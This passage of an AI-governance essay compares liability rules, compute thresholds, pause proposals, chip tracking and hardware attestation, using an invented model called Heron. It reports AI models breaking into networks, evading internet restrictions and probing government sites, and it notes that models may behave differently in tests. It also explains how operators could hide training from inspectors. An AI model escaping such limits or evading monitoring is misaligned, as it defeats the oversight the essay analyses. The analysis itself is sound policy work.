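Liability law lets a company release what it likes, but a court can make it pay if somebody is hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

An injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Because AI is hard for outsiders to examine, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if proof would be excessively difficult. People can claim for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but a company cannot claim for business losses if a model breaks into its network.

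The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posted a small model would be exempt. Heron's start-up would be less certain of the exemption if it published the weights to attract customers for its other services. A company that built a medical product on the free weights would be liable for that product either way.

Fine-tuning complicates a claim further. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. A person harmed by an altered copy of Heron might be left with a claim against someone anonymous who has no money. To hold the original developer liable, the victim would have to argue that Heron was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove. If Heron is closed, the victim can sue an identifiable company that has records of what the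 model did.

The SAFE AI Act would hold American developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That fits the case in which Mythos 5 entered a security company's database without anyone intending it to, but fits less well if a criminal deliberately uses Heron to make a pathogen.

### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts already apply a stricter rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite. A company that blasts must pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution and nothing was defective. The rule covers uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk that care cannot remove. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed applying it to the training and deployment of frontier models.

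Whether AI qualifies depends on which activity is being judged. More than a billion people use AI, which makes using it as common as driving, but only a few companies train frontier models. Weil's proposal is therefore more persuasive when applied to those companies than to their customers. Even for the companies, a court would need evidence that a serious risk remains after careful testing, and there is still little evidence on biological misuse.

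A court would also have to decide whether a criminal's choice breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Alaska held a company strictly liable after thieves deliberately blew up its explosives store. By analogy, a developer might be liable for an attack with stolen weights, and the case for liability would be stronger if the developer had released the weights publicly. But the explosives damaged buildings near the store, whereas someone with a copy of Heron would still have to assemble a laboratory and grow a virus.

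Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose publishing Heron carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, and the company was worth $2 billion. Then

expected harm = $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

expected payment = $2 billion ÷ 1,000 = $2 million

The company would take account of one five-hundredth of the danger. Weil suggests requiring developers to carry insurance and having courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster the company risked. The insurance could follow the model of American nuclear power, where reactor operators each carry about $500 million in private cover and share the cost of a worse accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. An insurer would probably charge far more for open Heron than for closed Heron, or refuse to cover the open version, which would amount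 to a private licensing decision.

### Heron under each treatment

| Treatment | Trigger | Who decides | Closed Heron | Open Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Levels | Results of dangerous-ability tests | The developer | Sold with screening and guarded weights | Held back, if the developer adopts the levels |
| US review framework | State-of-the-art hacking ability in a closed American model | The NSA's director sets the threshold | Not covered | Exempt |
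| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations, then company size | Developers and verifiers, with emergency powers for the commerce secretary | Not covered | Not covered |
| MONITOR Act, if it covers Heron | Planned release | The new regulator | Waits for approval | Waits for approval, with a harder case to make |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | The developer first, then the Commission | Strict duties | The same duties, harder to meet |
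| EU product liability | An injury from a defective product | Courts | Developer can be sued | Developer may be exempt or hard to link to the harm |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | An injury from the activity | Courts | Pays for harm even if careful | The same, unless the criminal's act breaks the link |

For closed Heron, the treatments differ mostly in how much work they require of the developer, but for open Heron they differ on whether it can be released at all. The two American rules that don't cover Heron depend on a model's compute or hacking ability, while Heron's most serious risk is biological.

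### Do thresholds go stale?

Critics object that any fixed threshold will soon be in the wrong place. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer could match Heron two years later with an eighth of the compute:

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 8 = 4.5 × 10^24 operations

The new model would be as dangerous as Heron but fall below both the European and American thresholds. The July FRONTIER text makes this worse because it requires the regulator to review the threshold at least every two years but allows only increases. That protects small companies as everyone's training runs grow, but the regulator could never lower the threshold to catch a dangerous ability that smaller training runs had become able to produce. The EU's rules handle this better because the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it.

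Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act, thinks lawmakers should stop trying to write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he favours a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for results. The July text supports this by letting the regulator revoke a verifier's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. But the verifiers examine only the very largest developers, so they would never check Heron's cheaper successor. Competition among verifiers could also lead developers to choose the most lenient one, although a verifier that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence.

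Measuring abilities directly avoids the problem of cheaper training, but it still requires a sensible standard. A "state-of-the-art" standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that needs review this year might not need it next year, even though it can break into just as many networks.

### Do the rules favour large firms?

Large companies can bear the cost of lawyers, security teams and delays more easily than start-ups can. Some have also helped shape the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop. These examples suggest that a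 strict licence can keep competitors out, while a weak one can protect established companies from stronger rules.

The secret review framework gives large companies a more direct advantage, because a start-up cannot prepare for a threshold it has not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption for open weights reduces this disadvantage for now, but a developer whose model became much more capable could face rules that only its biggest rivals had read.

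Lawmakers usually respond by giving small companies lighter duties, as in the FRONTIER Act's tiers. This keeps costs down, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of what its model can do. Biosafety levels apply to small and large laboratories alike if they handle Ebola. A fairer approach would exempt small companies from paperwork but not from tests for the few most dangerous abilities, which the government could run free of charge.

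Secrecy is easier to fix. The government could publish which kinds of models need review, how long the review takes and how a company can challenge the result, while keeping its hacking tests secret. It has good reason to hide the tests, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass them.

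## What does each classification imply for a pause in development?

A pause would stop developers from making more capable models, whereas a licence governs whether people may use or publish a particular model. If models are hazardous materials, a pause resembles a halt to making plutonium, which inspectors can check by watching a few large plants. If models are software, it resembles a ban on writing programs, which would apply to anyone with a computer. The largest training runs fall between the two because they are calculations that only a big industrial site can carry out.

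### Plutonium plants and programmers

The United States, Russia, Britain and France have said they no longer make fissile material for weapons. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty that would bind every country, but governments have never agreed on one. Pakistan has been the main opponent, because a halt would leave India with a larger stock. A halt to production limits future bombs but does not remove existing ones, so a country that is behind has reason to refuse.

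A ban on programming would be far more intrusive. A student can train a small language model at home, and the police could enforce a ban on such training only by searching private computers. It would also invite a free-speech challenge like the one Daniel Bernstein brought against the encryption controls.

Size separates a frontier training run from the student's project. Belfield puts the training of GPT-2, from 2019, at about 2 × 10^21 operations and that of GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. Suppose an H100 chip manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed. A server with eight of them would take

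2 × 10^21 ÷ (8 × 5 × 10^14) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days, for GPT-2

2 × 10^25 ÷ (8 × 5 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 160 years, for GPT-4.

To train GPT-4 in 90 days, a developer would need about 5,100 such chips, which draw as much electricity as several thousand homes. A limit on runs of that size would restrict the use of large amounts of physical equipment. Programmers could still write any training program they liked but could not run it at full scale. The hazardous-material comparison therefore suits a pause on large runs, as long as dangerous models still need them.

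### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest detailed design for a pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably escape human control and could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training runs by size.

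| Training compute | Rule | Models of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed | GPT-2 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3, from 2020 |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1, the larger gpt-oss, GPT-4 |

The upper limit is low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or equivalent chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

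The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

### Institutions that could order a pause

Belfield's proposal would let governments stop one training run without stopping all of them. At first, developers would have to notify their government before any run above 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Later, regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they do with rocket launches. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that each country enforced the rules. A second treaty, modelled on the NPT, would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified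 their rules.

Access to chips gives countries a reason to join. MIRI's plan would similarly offer members AI infrastructure for permitted uses and aim chip export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement. In both plans, the incentive is weaker for any country that can make good enough chips itself. Belfield also expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold suits a regime for supervising those systems, but it would not keep AI abilities below a fixed level.

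"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of AI companies, asks for less. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but sets no threshold. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that the signatories want to prepare for a possible slowdown and are not asking for one now.

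### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because models increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He thinks extra time would be useful now because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

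Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would instead require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready.

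This kind of wait is closer to a quarantine than to a halt in production, because the developer can still train and sell the model and only one use is off limits. Amodei relies on outside evaluators to check compliance, since counting chips would not show whether a company had obeyed. The evaluators would have the same access as employees and could check which model the researchers were using, but only if the company let them in.

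The wait would probably delay superintelligence only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The longer delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The exact numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reason for the small effect does not.

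Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. That is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to delay superintelligence. The wait could still let evaluators examine a model before it starts to shape the next one, though 14 days is short for that too, given that Anthropic took seven months to discover a break-in by one of its own models.

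### Counting the chips

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique identity, record every sale in a registry and audit random samples. A chip that left the factory but never reached its declared owner would then show up as missing.

The registry would not cover chips that companies had already sold. Scher and colleagues would look for those through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. They argue that the absolute number of hidden chips matters, however small a share of the total it is. Suppose inspectors found 99% of ten million H100s. The other 100,000, working together, could perform

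100,000 × 5 × 10^14 = 5 × 10^19 operations a second

and would reach MIRI's upper limit in

10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^19) = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

A single site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because it would need its own large power supply. Several smaller sites would be easier to hide but harder to use for a single training run.

Small clusters are a weakness even if every owner obeys the declaration rule. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. Inspectors could therefore miss many training runs large enough to need their approval, though probably not one large enough to be banned outright.

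### Watching what data centres do

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas small groups of chips work separately when a company uses a model to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could look for this difference in power use and network traffic, and compare their findings with the operator's reports. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job cannot answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

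These checks would detect an ordinary training run at a declared site. They work less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use. An operator could also disguise one kind of work as the other. Monitoring declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one.

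### Chips that attest to what they run

Hardware attestation would let an inspector check what software a chip has loaded. The manufacturer builds into each chip a secret key that the owner cannot read. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its loaded software and uses the key to sign the fingerprint and the number. The inspector then checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved program.

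If a chip used a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the software and model it was running, an inspector could detect altered software or an unapproved model without reading the company's code. But a training program has the same fingerprint whether it runs for an hour or a year, so the chip would also need a tamper-proof count of its operations. Older chips lack the necessary features, and owners could refuse to install updates. A government with the chip in its own laboratory might extract the key.

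Scher and colleagues consider the technology too immature to rely on and would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Scher also points out that film and music companies have long used methods similar to restricting chips to approved models to stop people copying their products, with poor results.

### Limits on research

Controls on chips do not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so MIRI's plan also restricts research. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. This is how some of the most promising ones work.

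| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Secret projects that an insider wants to expose | Small, loyal teams |
| Interviews with researchers | Work that somebody admits to or describes inconsistently | People who lie well |
| Automatic review of a company's code | Banned experiments at declared companies | Code that the company keeps from the reviewer |
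| Checking large training runs for new methods | A secretly developed method used on monitored chips | The same method used on hidden chips |
| Testing new models | Abilities that have improved without explanation | Models that nobody submits, or that behave differently in tests |

Several of these measures have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept permanent inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

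Early experiments often use too few chips for inspectors to detect reliably. Scher expects the law to work partly by deterrence, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. Automation could undo much of that, because a secret project run by AI models needs only chips, not skilled staff who might talk.

The software comparison is strongest for limits on research, because they restrict what people write and tell one another, whereas limits on training restrict machinery. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, and defend it only on the grounds that a limit on compute would not last without it.

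### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After t years, a run at the limit produces a model that would have needed this much compute at the start:

equivalent compute = limit × 2^t

Scher and colleagues use a faster rate, estimated from past trends: each year the compute needed is a third of what it was the year before. The table applies both rates to MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations.

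| Years after the limit starts | Need halves each year | Need falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 5.9 × 10^28 |

If the compute needed halves every year, a legal run would match today's runs of 10^26 operations after 6.6 years. At the faster rate, it would take 4.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size could suddenly weaken the limit.

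An agency could respond by lowering the limit, as Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, the agency would have to lower the limit from 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^22 after five years and 10^22 after 6.6 years to hold abilities steady. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in two weeks, so inspectors would by then need to monitor ordinary business equipment, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it worked.

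The table assumes that research continues at full speed. If a ban cut research to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the need would halve every ten years and a hundredfold gain would take 66 years. Progress would probably slow less, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. But whether a hundredfold gain takes seven years or several decades depends mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

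### Models that people already have

A pause would not withdraw any published model. Kimi K3, for example, can run on 16 H200 chips. These calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory, so the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored could still run the model.

People could also keep improving such models. Take Heron, the invented model with 200 billion parameters, and suppose its developer had published the weights before the pause. If the rules counted only the new training, anyone could fine-tune Heron without approval on up to

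10^22 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.3 billion tokens.

That is about 28 times as much text as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. A later agreement would have to control running models as well as training them, which would require much closer surveillance.

Even a late pause would help some defenders, such as hospitals that are slow to replace old equipment. If frontier models stopped improving, attackers' tools would still get better, but more slowly.

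### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI halted part of its work twice in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products also continued.

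The company used the time to isolate its test systems better and monitor more of its models' activity. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer".

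OpenAI announced the second halt on 25 September, after another model had got around the limits on its internet access. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that the incident happened on 20 September and that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. It also reports that the halt covered internal training and tests but not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one. On 28 September the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

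A company can therefore stop quickly when it has a specific fault to fix, and it will accept some loss to do it. Both halts were partial, though, and OpenAI alone could decide when to resume. They are good evidence that safety pauses are practical inside a company, but they provide almost no evidence that one company can slow the field.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have recognized that limit. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Such a deal might need government approval, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

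### Rivals who continue

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where all would be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the others do. The same problem exists between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together and did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

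President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Condon quotes him as saying that because the United States was far ahead of China, it would not be "putting on brakes". That same week, he and President Xi had agreed to share information about AI dangers.

The usual reply is that a pause should bind both countries and rely on inspections rather than trust. China's position would also be better than Pakistan's in the fissile-material talks. The United States would keep its stronger existing models, but under a common limit China could eventually train new models as good as any new American ones. That makes the deal more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, so it could appeal to an American president only if he feared superintelligence more than losing that lead.

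### Secret projects

A secret project could break the agreement without anyone knowing whom to punish. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem in verification. The best reply is that a government would have to hide chips, electricity and people at once, and that one defector could expose the project.

How reassuring that is depends on the purpose of the pause. A small secret project does limited damage if the aim is to give hospitals and software companies time to improve their defences, but one success anywhere defeats a pause meant to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's agreement has another weakness. It leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, which means a country that openly withdrew could soon resume training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their factories might delay such a country by a decade or more, but they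 chose the milder version to preserve AI's benefits.

### Who would hold the power?

A pause gives whoever runs it a lot of power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic's version of the waiting period does not obviously favour the company, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier and so delays the leader most. But Anthropic chose the length itself and can change it, which supports Karpf's main point.

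Government control carries its own risk, because officials who track chips, question researchers and read code could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that not halting is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply persuades only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since everyone else would be accepting immediate surveillance for an uncertain benefit.

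An expiry date would limit the power of either kind of overseer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a 90-day limit on emergency orders. A halt meant to last for decades would need many renewals under such a limit, and any government that wanted to resume development could decline to renew it.
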